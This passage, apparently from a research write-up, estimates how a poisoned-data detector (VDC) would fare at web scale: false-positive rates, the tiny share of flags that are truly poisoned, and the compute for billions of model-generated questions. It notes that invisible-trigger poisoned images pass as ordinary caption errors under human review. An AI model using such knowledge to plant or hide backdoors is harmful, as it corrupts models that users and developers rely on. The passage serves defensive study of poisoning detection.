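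$$399{,}960{,}000 \times 0.0275 \approx 11{,}000{,}000$$

clean ones. The share of flagged images that are really poisoned would be

$$\frac{39{,}964}{39{,}964 + 11{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.4\%.$$

How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flags. Deleting all 11 million flagged images would remove less than 3% of the data, and a developer might well accept that. The loss would do more harm if it fell mainly on rare subjects or unusual views. If people had to inspect the flagged images to find out whether someone had attacked the dataset, they would see about 275 clean images for every poisoned one. A poisoned image with an invisible trigger would look to them like any other caption error.

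In a real web collection, many of the other flagged pairs would have bad captions and be worth deleting anyway. But there is no reason to expect the false positive rate to be the same for captions that loosely describe their images as it is for CIFAR-10.

The quiz would also take a lot of computation. CIFAR-10 has ten class names, so GPT-3.5-turbo had to write only 40 specific questions for the whole dataset. Captions mostly differ from one another, so a language model would have to write new questions for nearly every pair. At six questions per image, as in CIFAR-10, a vision-language model would then have to answer 2.4 billion questions. The false positive rate would also have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flags to be right, which is about 1/275 of VDC's rate on CIFAR-10.
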